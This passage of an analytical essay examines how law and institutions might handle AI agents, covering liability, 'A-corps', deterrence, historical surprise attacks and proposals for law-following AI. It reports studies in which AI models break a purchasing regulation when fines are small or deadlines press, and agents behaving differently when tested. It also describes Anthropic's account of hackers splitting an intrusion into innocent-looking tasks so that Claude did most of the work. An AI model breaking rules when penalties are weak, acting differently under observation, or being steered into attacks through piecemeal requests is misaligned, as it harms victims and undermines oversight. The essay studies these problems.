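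Victims may still get their money back, because civil courts do not always require proof of a guilty mind. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Krook would go further and make users and helpers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, when they take risks that are common knowledge. English law already treats people who keep tigers in roughly this way. The rule seems fair for a user who profits from an agent, but harsh for a helper who earned £20 from one errand.

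### Which agent did it?

The example so far has involved only one agent, but *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case with many. A user lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-weight agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in this group has connected his home to a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-weight agents no longer exist, and the records name an agent that nobody admits to running.

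Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links an agent's action to a human or company that a court could hold responsible. "Thick" identity picks out which pieces of software share the same goals and so count as one agent. A court needs only thin identity to make a user pay, but it would need thick identity to punish an agent directly.

Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules legislators are writing assume a single agent, although agents already pass parts of a job to agents from other companies. In May 2026 Argentina's government proposed a law to allow companies run entirely by AI agents. These companies would pay for any harm their agents caused. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib object in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that a victim first has to know which company's agents caused the harm. Schemes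 to identify agents could help, but an agent can carry a false name, so courts would have to check that evidence too.

### Whether a penalty can deter an AI system

Arbel and colleagues think that identifying a human is often not enough. If a Walmart employee starts killing people, courts can punish the employee as well as the company, because he knows his own plans and can easily stop himself. An AI agent may likewise be the only party able to prevent what it is about to do. Without claiming that agents are conscious, they argue that agents already change their methods when one becomes slow or expensive, so agents should also respond if breaking the law makes their goals harder to reach.

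One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would hold the money and computing power that the agents need, which a court could seize. Suppose an agent runs an A-corp with $500,000 and could gain $50,000 by fraud. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a court will find out and seize $200,000, the expected loss is $20,000 and the fraud is profitable. If the chance is 30 per cent, the expected loss is $60,000 and an agent that calculates correctly will obey the law.

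The deterrent fails if the company has little money. A company with only $40,000 of its own could lose at most $90,000, including the $50,000 it gained from the fraud. At a 30 per cent risk, its expected loss would be $27,000, so the fraud would be profitable again. This is Shavell's problem of defendants who cannot pay, and an owner could create it deliberately by setting up many A-corps with few assets. A fine imposed next year also gives an agent no reason to avoid fraud if its task ends tonight.

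Arbel and colleagues also expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt, leaving those whose agents work towards consistent goals. But consistent goals can be criminal, and an A-corp that commits fraud without getting caught will have more money than its honest rivals. The threat of bankruptcy would therefore favour lawful behaviour only where crimes were likely to be detected.

Krook doubts that punishing an agent makes sense. A court could punish one copy, but the user can open a new chat and start again. Punishing the whole model would also stop copies that did nothing wrong. Krook would still keep the user liable, while accepting that fining an A-corp would avoid part of this problem.

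Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, lists sanctions that courts could in principle use against an AI agent, from confiscating its assets to altering or destroying it. He sees several obstacles. Developers may not want to build in penalties that could cost them business, highly capable agents may become impossible to switch off, and an agent's motives may be so unlike a person's that threats do not work. The last obstacle matters less for disabling an agent, which does not depend on the agent responding to threats.

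Kolt is more hopeful about an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, not just as a list of penalties to avoid. An agent with that attitude would obey even when nobody was watching. Kolt admits that this may be hard to build, and harder to verify, because agents often behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. O'Keefe (2025) points out a legal obstacle in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, which is that the law places duties on persons, so AI agents currently have no legal duties to follow.

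Kolt expects AI agents to use the law as well as be subject to it. If an agent buys market data under a contract and the data never arrive, the agent has no right to sue, but a human could bring the case for it. If billions of agents make contracts, the courts' backlog would grow greatly even if only a tiny share of those contracts ended in court.

Agents are also starting to help make and enforce law. A Brazilian city used AI to draft a law in 2023, and some American judges use it for research and drafting. Kolt expects agents to look for tax evasion and perhaps to choose which offenders to pursue. Most of these systems will probably be built on a few models, so one error could appear in many places. A court that used AI to handle a large volume of AI-written claims might judge an agent with help from the same model that ran it, and the court's AI could miss the same things the agent missed.

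### Traffic police and the empty driver's seat

Driverless cars are already a test of some of these ideas. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The officers said their ticket books had no option for a car without a driver, so they told Waymo about the mistake and let the car go.

Lawmakers have solved much of this problem for self-driving cars by directing traffic enforcement at the owner or manufacturer. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator when police enforce traffic law, even if the owner is not in the car. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the state's motor vehicle department. This approach suits traffic offences because most do not require a guilty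 mind. Fraud does, so a law that automatically held users guilty of their AI agents' fraud would punish people who had no idea what their agents were doing.

California used a much stronger sanction on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

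The state restricted Waymo's permission to operate, which stopped the dangerous behaviour and gave the company a strong financial reason to correct it. The state did not have to decide whether a car had meant to evade the police, work out which engineer had made the mistake, or deter the software. A correction can also reach every car in the fleet, whereas a fine for one human driver does little to change how others drive.

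Bans like this can lead to injuries if passengers go back to driving themselves. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles and does not show whether its cars handle closed freeways safely, so a ban limited to freeways seems reasonable.

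California could act quickly because Waymo needs its permission to operate, has plenty of money to lose and runs cars that can be identified by their number plates. The user in Krook's example needed nobody's permission to start his agent. If he had hidden his identity and run an open-weight model on rented servers, the state would have had no permit to withdraw and perhaps nobody to notify.

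## Do institutions notice unfamiliar dangers and reform in time?

There may be no office responsible for spotting an unfamiliar danger. Pessimists believe institutions overlook threats unlike the ones they know, while optimists reply that institutions reform quickly once such a threat has hurt them.

Five surprises between 1961 and 2010 help test both claims. Hijackers, a doomsday cult and al-Qaeda meant to do harm, while a student's computer worm and a set of trading programs did more damage than their owners seem to have intended.

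### Hijackings before airlines searched passengers

In May 1961 an armed passenger forced an American airliner to fly to Cuba. Congress soon made hijacking a federal crime punishable by death, but the threat had little visible effect. Between 1968 and 1972 hijackers seized more than 130 American aircraft, at first mostly to reach Cuba and later often to demand money.

Airlines could have stopped many hijackings sooner. By late 1969 Eastern Air Lines was using metal detectors on passengers who matched a list of behaviours common among hijackers. But airlines opposed searching everyone because they expected it to cost a lot and drive customers away. A plane diverted to Cuba usually came back within a day or two with everyone safe, so airlines told crews to cooperate.

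In November 1972 three men hijacked a Southern Airways flight and threatened to crash it into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Less than a month later the government ordered airlines to screen all passengers and their hand luggage from January 1973. Hijackings of American airliners fell from more than two dozen in 1972 to almost none the next year.

Besides the new screening, Cuba agreed in February 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers. The economist William Landes later estimated that without screening and a higher chance of capture, there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings between 1973 and 1976 in addition to the 11 that took place. The reform worked very well, but it came almost 12 years after the first hijacking. The danger was well known by then, but the airlines had found it cheaper to put up with hijackings than to prevent them.

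### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He apparently wanted it to spread quietly, but a design mistake made it infect the same machines repeatedly until they became unusable. It reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

A 1972 report for the US Air Force had already described the buffer overflow, one of the flaws that the 1988 Morris worm exploited. An attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside memory for, and the excess can run as instructions. In December 1987, a Christmas greeting that mailed itself to each recipient's contacts had also clogged IBM's internal network. But the internet still belonged mainly to universities, laboratories and military sites that trusted one another, and nobody had the job of coordinating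 a defence.

Within about a day, programmers worked out how to stop the worm, but they had trouble telling anyone because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. On the first night, a friend of Morris's had anonymously posted instructions for stopping it, which arrived late for much the same reason.

Within weeks of the Morris worm, the US Defense Department's research agency paid for a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff collected reports of attacks, identified the faulty software and told users how to fix it. The courts also acted quickly. The United States already had a law against computer crime, unlike the Philippines at the time of ILOVEYOU, and a jury convicted Morris in January 1990.

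Software companies took much longer to deal with the underlying flaw. CERT made it easier to respond to an attack, but it could not make anyone write safer programs. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red used another buffer overflow to infect more than 350,000 computers in under a day.

### What Japanese police knew about Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied Armageddon. On 20 March 1995, its members pierced bags of sarin, a nerve gas, with sharpened umbrellas on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack injured more than 6,000 people and killed 14, the last of whom died in 2020, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

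The police had plenty of reasons to suspect the cult by then. A lawyer who opposed it had disappeared with his wife and son in 1989. In April 1994 other lawyers told police in Kanagawa prefecture that Asahara was talking about sarin in his sermons. Two months later cult members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people.

Local police wrongly focused on Yoshiyuki Kono, a victim of the Matsumoto attack. Officers had found chemicals in his house and sarin in his pond. The profile *Kōno Yoshiyuki* describes how suspicion moved away from him only after the Tokyo attack. *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* reviews a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation at Japan's National Police Agency. It reports that by early August 1994 investigators already knew that the injured included a judge hearing a lawsuit about Aum, and that a company linked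 to the cult had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin.

On 16 November the agency's laboratory reported traces of sarin in soil from beside an Aum facility near Mount Fuji. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) gives Kakimi's account of the next four months. Nine days after the report, his bureau drew up a plan to search the cult's buildings with 600 investigators. Senior officials discussed it for an hour on 15 December and decided it was too early. In late February the bureau scheduled the search for early March, now with about 3,000 investigators, and on 17 March it agreed with the Tokyo police to search on 22 March. The two forces were still arguing about the arrangements the day before the attack.

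By then the suspicion was already public. The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, had reported the sarin traces on its front page on 1 January, according to FCCJ, the foreign correspondents' club in Tokyo.

Legal obstacles caused part of the delay. Police wanted to base the searches on two cases in which the cult had held people captive, but they lacked the evidence to arrest anyone. Facts and Details' *Trials of Aum Shinrokyo Cult Members and Fate of the Cult* reports that Tatsuo Kainaka, a senior Tokyo prosecutor at the time, said "there was no law to punish production of sarin".

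The organisation of the police also contributed to the delay. Japan's prefectures have separate forces, and only three had jurisdiction over crimes linked to Aum. The Tokyo police had the people and equipment for a large raid but had no case of their own until 28 February, when cult members abducted a man in Tokyo, who died in captivity. Senior officers also feared that a raid on a sarin plant could kill their own staff, and they needed protective suits from the armed forces.

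Habit also mattered, as Japan's security agencies were still organised to watch communists (Hughes, 1998). *Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, the Changing Nature of Terrorism* found that until 1996 the main investigative bureau of the Public Security Investigation Agency dealt only with the Communist Party, radical groups and labour groups. The agency had no section for religious groups and regarded them as outside its responsibilities. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 1995) reported that no American law enforcement or intelligence agency had seen Aum as dangerous before the subway attack, although it had an estimated 40,000 to 60,000 members and more than $1 billion.

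"We didn't expect an attack," Kakimi said in an interview reported by The Japan Times (2025). His bureau probably didn't expect one on the subway, but it had connected Aum with sarin four months before the attack. The case is fairly good evidence that institutions overlook unfamiliar threats at first, and better evidence that they hesitate after noticing them.

An earlier raid might not have saved everyone. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, Asahara ordered the subway attack to prevent a raid he expected. Six of his followers were serving in the Tokyo police, so someone may have warned him. WWRN's *Aum tip preceded attack* quotes the national police chief, Takaji Kunimatsu, as saying that he had information that the cult might act before the raid. A search in December could have found the sarin or provoked the same attack three months sooner.

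Japan's parliament acted quickly once the attack had happened. *Chemical Weapons*, a page from the trade ministry, METI, dates the new Chemical Weapons Prohibition Law to 5 April, 16 days after the attack. The law's controls on sarin took effect a month later. In 1996 parliament also made it easier for prefectural police forces to investigate organised crime outside their own areas.

Controlling the cult took longer. The Public Security Investigation Agency tried to use a 1952 law against subversive groups, which it had never fully applied, even during the Cold War. Hughes suspects that the agency was partly trying to justify its existence now that communism had faded. In early 1997 an independent commission rejected the attempt because it saw too little evidence that the weakened cult could attack again. In 1999 Parliament passed a new law that, according to Cult Education Institute's *Japan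 OKs laws to restrain cults*, let officials put Aum under surveillance and inspect its buildings whenever they thought it necessary. The commission's refusal suggests that legal safeguards can survive a terrible attack, though they delayed the surveillance for years.

### The warnings before September 2001

On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners and killed almost 3,000 people, most of them by flying two of the planes into the World Trade Center in New York. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report, describes failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. In an executive summary quoted by OnTheIssues, the commissioners ranked the failure of imagination as the most important.

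But several people had imagined something very similar. In early 1995 a member of a plot against airliners told Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists flew a small jet full of explosives towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but had no procedure for getting instructions from the president, and the exercise ended without clearly resolving the problem.

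In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among several possibilities. They thought it unlikely, because hijackers who killed themselves could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners also considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would hit the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for a war in Korea.

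Earlier hijackings may even have made things worse by teaching crews to cooperate, which was sensible when hijackers wanted money or a flight to Cuba. The men who threatened Oak Ridge in 1972 had shown that a hijacked plane could be a weapon, but airlines still trained crews for the older kind of hijacking.

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the government had developed a good method for avoiding surprise attacks after Pearl Harbor but had hardly used it against al-Qaeda. Analysts work out how an enemy might attack, identify signs of preparation, collect information about those signs, and build defences against the most dangerous possibilities. If they had considered how al-Qaeda might use aircraft as weapons, they would soon have realised that it needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to look for.

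In July 2001 an FBI report from Arizona described possible terrorists taking flight training. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's director received a briefing on the case headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", yet the FBI's acting director did not hear of the arrest until 11 September. Nobody had set up the warning system to look for trainee pilots, so neither the Arizona report nor the news of the arrest affected it.

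Officials also disagreed about how serious a threat al-Qaeda was. It had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 11 September 2001, and some thought of it as a nuisance. The CIA set up a branch for long-term analysis of the threat in July 2001, and the branch's chief started work on 10 September. The Commission admits that a major effort is hardest to organise while a problem still looks minor.

The government's usual options were to put individual terrorists on trial or to punish a hostile state with sanctions or war. Neither fit al-Qaeda, which could do damage on the scale of a war but had no territory or citizens to threaten. An AI agent without an identifiable owner would put a government in a similar position.

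The first successful adaptation took little more than an hour. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others and attacked the hijackers, and it crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Official reforms took longer:

- In October 2001 Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers.
- In November it created a federal agency to screen air passengers.
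- By April 2003 airlines had to have reinforced cockpit doors.
- In December 2004 Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies and gave a new National Counterterrorism Center the job of combining their information.

Senate staff investigating Aum asked in October 1995 whether the United States needed such a centre. The country created one only nine years later, after an attack on its own soil, which suggests that governments learn much less from disasters in other countries than from their own.

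The new centre was also far from perfect. In December 2009 a man boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear, although his father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him. Several agencies held relevant information but failed to put it together. The bomb did not explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

The Patriot Act was the fastest of these reforms but not the most useful. The government used one part of it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. An official oversight board later found no case in which this had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended the programme in 2015. Reinforced cockpit doors cost much less and do not invade anyone's privacy, but the deadline for fitting them came almost a year and a half after the Act.

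### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators published their explanation in September. An investment fund had used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, which are contracts whose value depends on future share prices. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell even faster.

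An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange in Chicago paused trading for five seconds, and the futures price began to recover. Many individual shares had no such protection, and some briefly sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Regulators had seen automated selling make a crash worse in October 1987 and had responded by introducing market-wide trading halts, but the Flash Crash of 2010 was too small to trigger them. Five weeks after the Flash Crash, regulators approved a five-minute pause in trading a large company's shares if their price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 a more flexible system of price limits began to replace these pauses. But on one day in August 2015 the new system halted trading more than 1,200 times, which made it harder to work out what some funds were worth.

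Police work was much slower. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who had traded from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash by placing huge orders that he meant to cancel, a trick called spoofing. The Chicago exchange had questioned him about his orders before the crash, yet the regulators' report did not mention him. Experts still dispute how much he contributed. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 an American judge spared him further time in prison.

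The five-second pause worked without anyone knowing about Sarao or understanding why prices were falling, which supports the optimists' argument for resilience. But it had to be installed in advance, and it protected only the market that had it.

### Comparing the delays

The table takes one early warning and one reform that dealt with a main weakness in each case.

| Case | Early warning | Main reason for delay | Harm | Reform | Warning to reform | Harm to reform |
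|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | Hijacking to Cuba, May 1961 | Airlines feared the cost | More than 130 aircraft seized, 1968–72 | Screening of all passengers, January 1973 | Almost 12 years | About 5 years from the start of the wave |
| Morris worm | Self-mailing greeting, December 1987 | Nobody was responsible | About 6,000 computers disrupted | CERT, late 1988 | About 1 year | Weeks |
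| Aum Shinrikyo | Report of sermons on sarin, April 1994 | Divided police forces and weak evidence | 14 killed, more than 6,000 injured | Wider police jurisdiction, 1996 | About 2 years | About 1 year |
| September 2001 | Talk of crashing a plane into the CIA, early 1995 | The threat seemed small and agencies did not combine information | Almost 3,000 killed | Reinforced cockpit doors, April 2003 | About 8 years | 19 months |
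| Flash Crash | Crash of October 1987 | Halts covered only the whole market | Shares fell 5 to 6 per cent in minutes | Pauses for individual shares, June 2010 | Almost 23 years | 5 weeks |

The time from warning to reform depends heavily on which warning one chooses. Counting from the FAA's 1999 analysis would cut the figure for the September 2001 attacks from eight years to less than four. Counting from the Air Force's 1972 report would raise the figure for the worm from one year to 16. The times from harm to reform are firmer, but they also depend on which reform one chooses. The figure for Aum would be almost five years if one counted to the surveillance law instead of to the widening of police jurisdiction.

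In every case, someone had seen a version of the danger beforehand, often someone inside the institution that later failed. Institutions therefore usually do contain people who notice unfamiliar threats, but those people lack the authority or money to act, or cannot persuade anyone who has them.

Familiar dangers can produce the same failures as unfamiliar ones. The official inquiries into Pearl Harbor, September 2001 and hurricanes Katrina and Rita all criticised a lack of imagination, poor sharing of information and a failure to act decisively. Hurricanes hit the American coast regularly, and forecasters can see them coming days ahead, so unfamiliarity cannot fully explain these failures.

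The second claim, that institutions rebuild quickly, is true of some of the cases. CERT and the trading pauses for individual shares took only weeks to set up, because one agency could decide and either pay for the reform itself or order firms to comply. The FAA's order to screen passengers also came quickly once the government had decided to act. Reforms that had to change how several agencies worked together, as in Japan's police and American intelligence, took longer.

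### How many chances institutions get

American authorities required universal screening only after more than 130 hijackings. They could wait that long because most passengers came home. The worm and the Flash Crash did even less lasting harm, since owners could clean up their computers and exchanges could cancel trades.

Aum and al-Qaeda gave institutions fewer chances to learn, and each chance came with greater harm. Aum attacked Matsumoto nine months before it attacked Tokyo with the same weapon, but police did not act on the first attack in time to prevent the second. Hughes also notes that the cult's attempts to use biological weapons failed. Had they succeeded, many more people might have died before anyone had reason to test the soil beside the cult's buildings.

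Whether an institution can safely learn from incidents depends on how many it needs before it reforms and how likely each one is to cause irreparable harm. Suppose that likelihood is 1 per cent. An institution that reforms after ten incidents has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding such harm during those ten. One that waits for 130, as the United States did with hijacking, has only a 27 per cent chance. If the risk is 20 per cent per incident, even an institution that reforms after ten has only an 11 per cent chance.

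Nobody knows these probabilities for AI agents. Fraud resembles the hijacking case, because each victim's loss is limited and police see thousands of examples. The Hugging Face break-in was also a survivable warning about agents that escape control. Institutions might not get a comparable second chance after an engineered pandemic or with a highly capable AI system that nobody could switch off, which is why advocates of earlier control worry about irreversible harm.

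History is not enough to determine how institutions would handle such a threat. Every society in the table survived and had time to hold an inquiry, so the cases are mostly evidence about harms for which learning afterwards is enough.

### Successes nobody sees and warnings nobody remembers

A list of famous surprises will make institutions look worse than they are, because disasters get inquiries while successful prevention often leaves little to study. American and Jordanian authorities uncovered al-Qaeda plots in late 1999, but these are much less famous than the attacks of September 2001. Before 2000, companies and governments repaired software that could not handle dates in the new century. Few serious failures followed, and people still argue over whether the repairs prevented a disaster or wasted money.

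Hindsight also makes institutions' failures look worse. The Commission quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of Pearl Harbor that a signal is always clear after the event. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports, probably hundreds of thousands. The CIA's counterterrorism centre had 30 to 40 analysts. If each report took an hour to check, 35 analysts would need more than a year and a half to check 100,000.

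Many frightening predictions also turn out to be wrong. After the Tokyo attack, several prominent politicians and scholars expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. The United States suffered no such attack in that time. A government that treated every prediction like the one about aircraft would waste a lot of money and restrict many harmless people.

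AI could help with part of this problem, because software can read 100,000 reports much faster than people can and compare what different agencies know. It would have been most useful to the American analysts who never connected flight schools with suicide attacks. It would have helped Kakimi less, because his officers already had the laboratory result and needed a decision.

The past cases may also be too encouraging, because none of these threats improved as fast as AI does. Hijackers in 1972 used much the same weapons and threats as in 1961, so screening still worked when it finally arrived. Suppose a threat doubles every six months. It would grow by about 14 per cent during a five-week reform like the one after the Flash Crash, ninefold during the 19 months it took to reinforce cockpit doors, and about a thousandfold over five years. A measure designed at the start of those five years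 might be useless by the end.

### What each side can take from these cases

Pessimists can point to cases where officials had good warnings and still waited. Japanese police had physical evidence of sarin, and the FAA had described a suicide hijacking in writing. Officials held back partly because acting on an uncertain danger was expensive or legally difficult. AI-enabled threats will often look just as uncertain at first, and they may grow considerably while officials wait for better evidence. On this view, better forecasting will achieve little unless someone has the duty and the power to act on it, which is one reason for proposals to create emergency bodies in advance.

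Optimists can answer that most of the reforms worked even though they were late. Passenger screening nearly ended a wave of hijackings that the threat of execution had barely affected. Japan has had no second attack like the one on the subway, and no hijacker has repeated al-Qaeda's 2001 attacks. None of this required anyone to predict the next attacker, because screening, strong cockpit doors and trading pauses work against many people with different motives.

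People who fear a stronger state can cite the same history. Frightened legislators passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the bulk collection of telephone records lasted until 2015. A rushed response to an AI disaster could leave the state with similar lasting powers and better software for using them.

The optimists are more convincing about fraud, hacking and market failures, provided that one agency has the authority to order a repair and the threat does not grow too quickly in the meantime. The pessimists are more convincing about attacks that could kill large numbers of people at the first attempt, because only reforms adopted on a warning alone can help. The closest example among the cases here is the Chicago exchange's trading pause, which was already in place when the Flash Crash began.

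## Moving prevention into AI systems and the services offenders need

Developers could build limits into AI agents in advance, as the Chicago exchange did with its trading pause. Governments could also make AI companies, banks and telecoms firms do more to stop an offence before the police hear of it.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

In his exchange with Rohin Shah, O'Keefe doubted that the threat of punishment would make owners keep their AI agents within the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, at least for high-stakes work.

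A law-following agent refuses illegal orders and avoids illegal methods when carrying out lawful ones. It refuses a shop owner's order to break into a rival's computers, and if he asks it to find out what the rival charges, it reads the rival's website instead of breaking in. In Krook's example, where a user asks an agent to make him lots of money, a law-following agent would not set up a pyramid scheme.

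O'Keefe and colleagues call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its owner and breaks the law whenever doing so helps the owner and the risk of getting caught is low. They think that without legal intervention, there may be a market for such agents.

They would start by requiring agents to obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic duties not to injure others, rather than every law perfectly, because murder matters more than jaywalking. An agent might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal, as careful people do. They are most confident about the requirement for agents that do government work, where a law-following agent would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials provide by refusing unlawful orders. They are unsure how far it should extend to private users.

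The proposal would give agents legal duties, which they now lack, without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds comparable arrangements in Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts, which are not legal persons but hold their own assets, can be sued, and need a regulator's approval before they start. The requirement of a guilty mind may also be manageable. A ban on lying to obtain property could apply to an agent's false statements alone, so a court would not have to decide what the agent believed.

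O'Keefe and colleagues give further reasons not to rely on punishment. Victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss, and legal immunities protect governments from many lawsuits. The law also uses more than penalties to control companies. American states grant charters only for lawful purposes, and a director who deliberately makes a company break the law breaches a duty to the company.

Some lawyers think liability could do more. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that several participants wanted to hold companies responsible for their AI agents much as employers are responsible for staff. Sceptics replied that insurers would often pay the damages, so liability would improve behaviour only if insurers could price the risk or push their customers to reduce it. Insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have improved security much.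 Few participants disputed that penalties would restrain AI agents working for governments less than they restrain human officials.

The proposal also offers something to people who fear a stronger state. If the police could trust most AI agents to obey the law, they would have less reason to search the computers of the agents' owners.

### When the law is unclear

An agent that worked out the law entirely for itself might reach conclusions no judge would accept, and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore lean towards having it predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude the chance of escaping conviction by hiding evidence, bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon, because the agent would still be breaking the law.

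Many rules that bind governments never reach a court, so an AI agent would have little basis for predicting how a court would apply them. Where courts do rule, one judge's unusual opinion could change the behaviour of millions of agents overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Somebody also has to decide whether agents should follow the wording of a law or its purpose. Hernandez Delgado warns that an agent trained on the wording will look for the nearest loophole, much as the model did in the experiment by Liu, Mou and colleagues. An agent that follows the purpose needs moral and social judgement, which reopens the disagreements about values that law was supposed to settle. Human judges face the same choice, but a higher court can correct their mistakes before they spread far.

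AI agents that obey every law could also cause trouble. Lawfare notes that they raise the same worry as police who enforce every law all the time. An agent might also learn that men commit more violent crime and refuse a man help it would have given a woman.

AI systems that obey the law would not prevent every abuse of power either. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) points out that lawful orders can still have intolerable results. A government with enough votes could change the law and then give the order. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) accordingly presents law as a supplement to other ways of making AI safe.

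### A test with printer cartridges

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants choosing a printer toner supplier for a simulated company. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked an environmental certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly. The models' instructions included a directive to keep costs down and a state regulation on purchases over $1,000.

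When the instructions said that the regulation required a certified supplier and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still obeyed every time, but the compliance rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 per cent to 34. If the chance of an audit is 10 per cent, the expected fine is $240, while breaking the rule saves $2,400. Gemini's compliance returned to 100 per cent when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Some agents, then, seem to treat a small penalty as an expense to weigh against the savings from breaking the rule.

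Pressure from a colleague reduced compliance more. With softer wording, the small fine and an urgent deadline, no model obeyed the law more than 9 per cent of the time. When the researchers then told the models to follow all laws whatever the user asked, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely, but no other model complied more than 45 per cent of the time.

The softer wording said only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, so some of these failures may reflect a vague instruction. The models also had not been built to be law-following agents. The experiment is good evidence that writing a law into an agent's instructions does not ensure that the agent obeys it, but it cannot show whether better training would work. The models mentioned the regulation in 96 per cent of the cases where they broke it, which would give supervisors some evidence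 of the violations.

In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), people given a task that didn't mention copyright chose protected works about as often as the proprietary models did. When both were told to respect copyright, people complied more often than every model. Open-weight models broke the law much more often when a user told them to ignore it.

A government that wanted to certify agents before use would have to allow for the problem Kolt raised, that agents often behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". Tests also have to resemble real work. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) measures how often agents break European law when given harmless requests, but it does not cover multi-step tasks, where an agent has more chances to go wrong. Questioning the models is easier but less informative, because an agent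 that reports great respect for the law might still break it when somebody is in a hurry. Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt gave nine models a version of a well-known survey on why people obey the law, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026).

### What an AI company can see

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its coding tool. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted organizations including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

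The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan.

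Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model often cannot identify a single request as part of a crime, but the company that runs the model can examine many requests and accounts together. The hackers' software sent several requests a second, faster than any person could work, and the sustained activity eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned victims and worked with the authorities.

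A police force waiting for a complaint might have learned of the campaign much later, or never. Still, courts can order hosting companies to hand over records that Anthropic has no right to see, and intelligence agencies can compare the attack with others by the same group. Arrests were unlikely if the hackers were working for the Chinese state, but a government, unlike a company, can impose sanctions or lodge a diplomatic protest.

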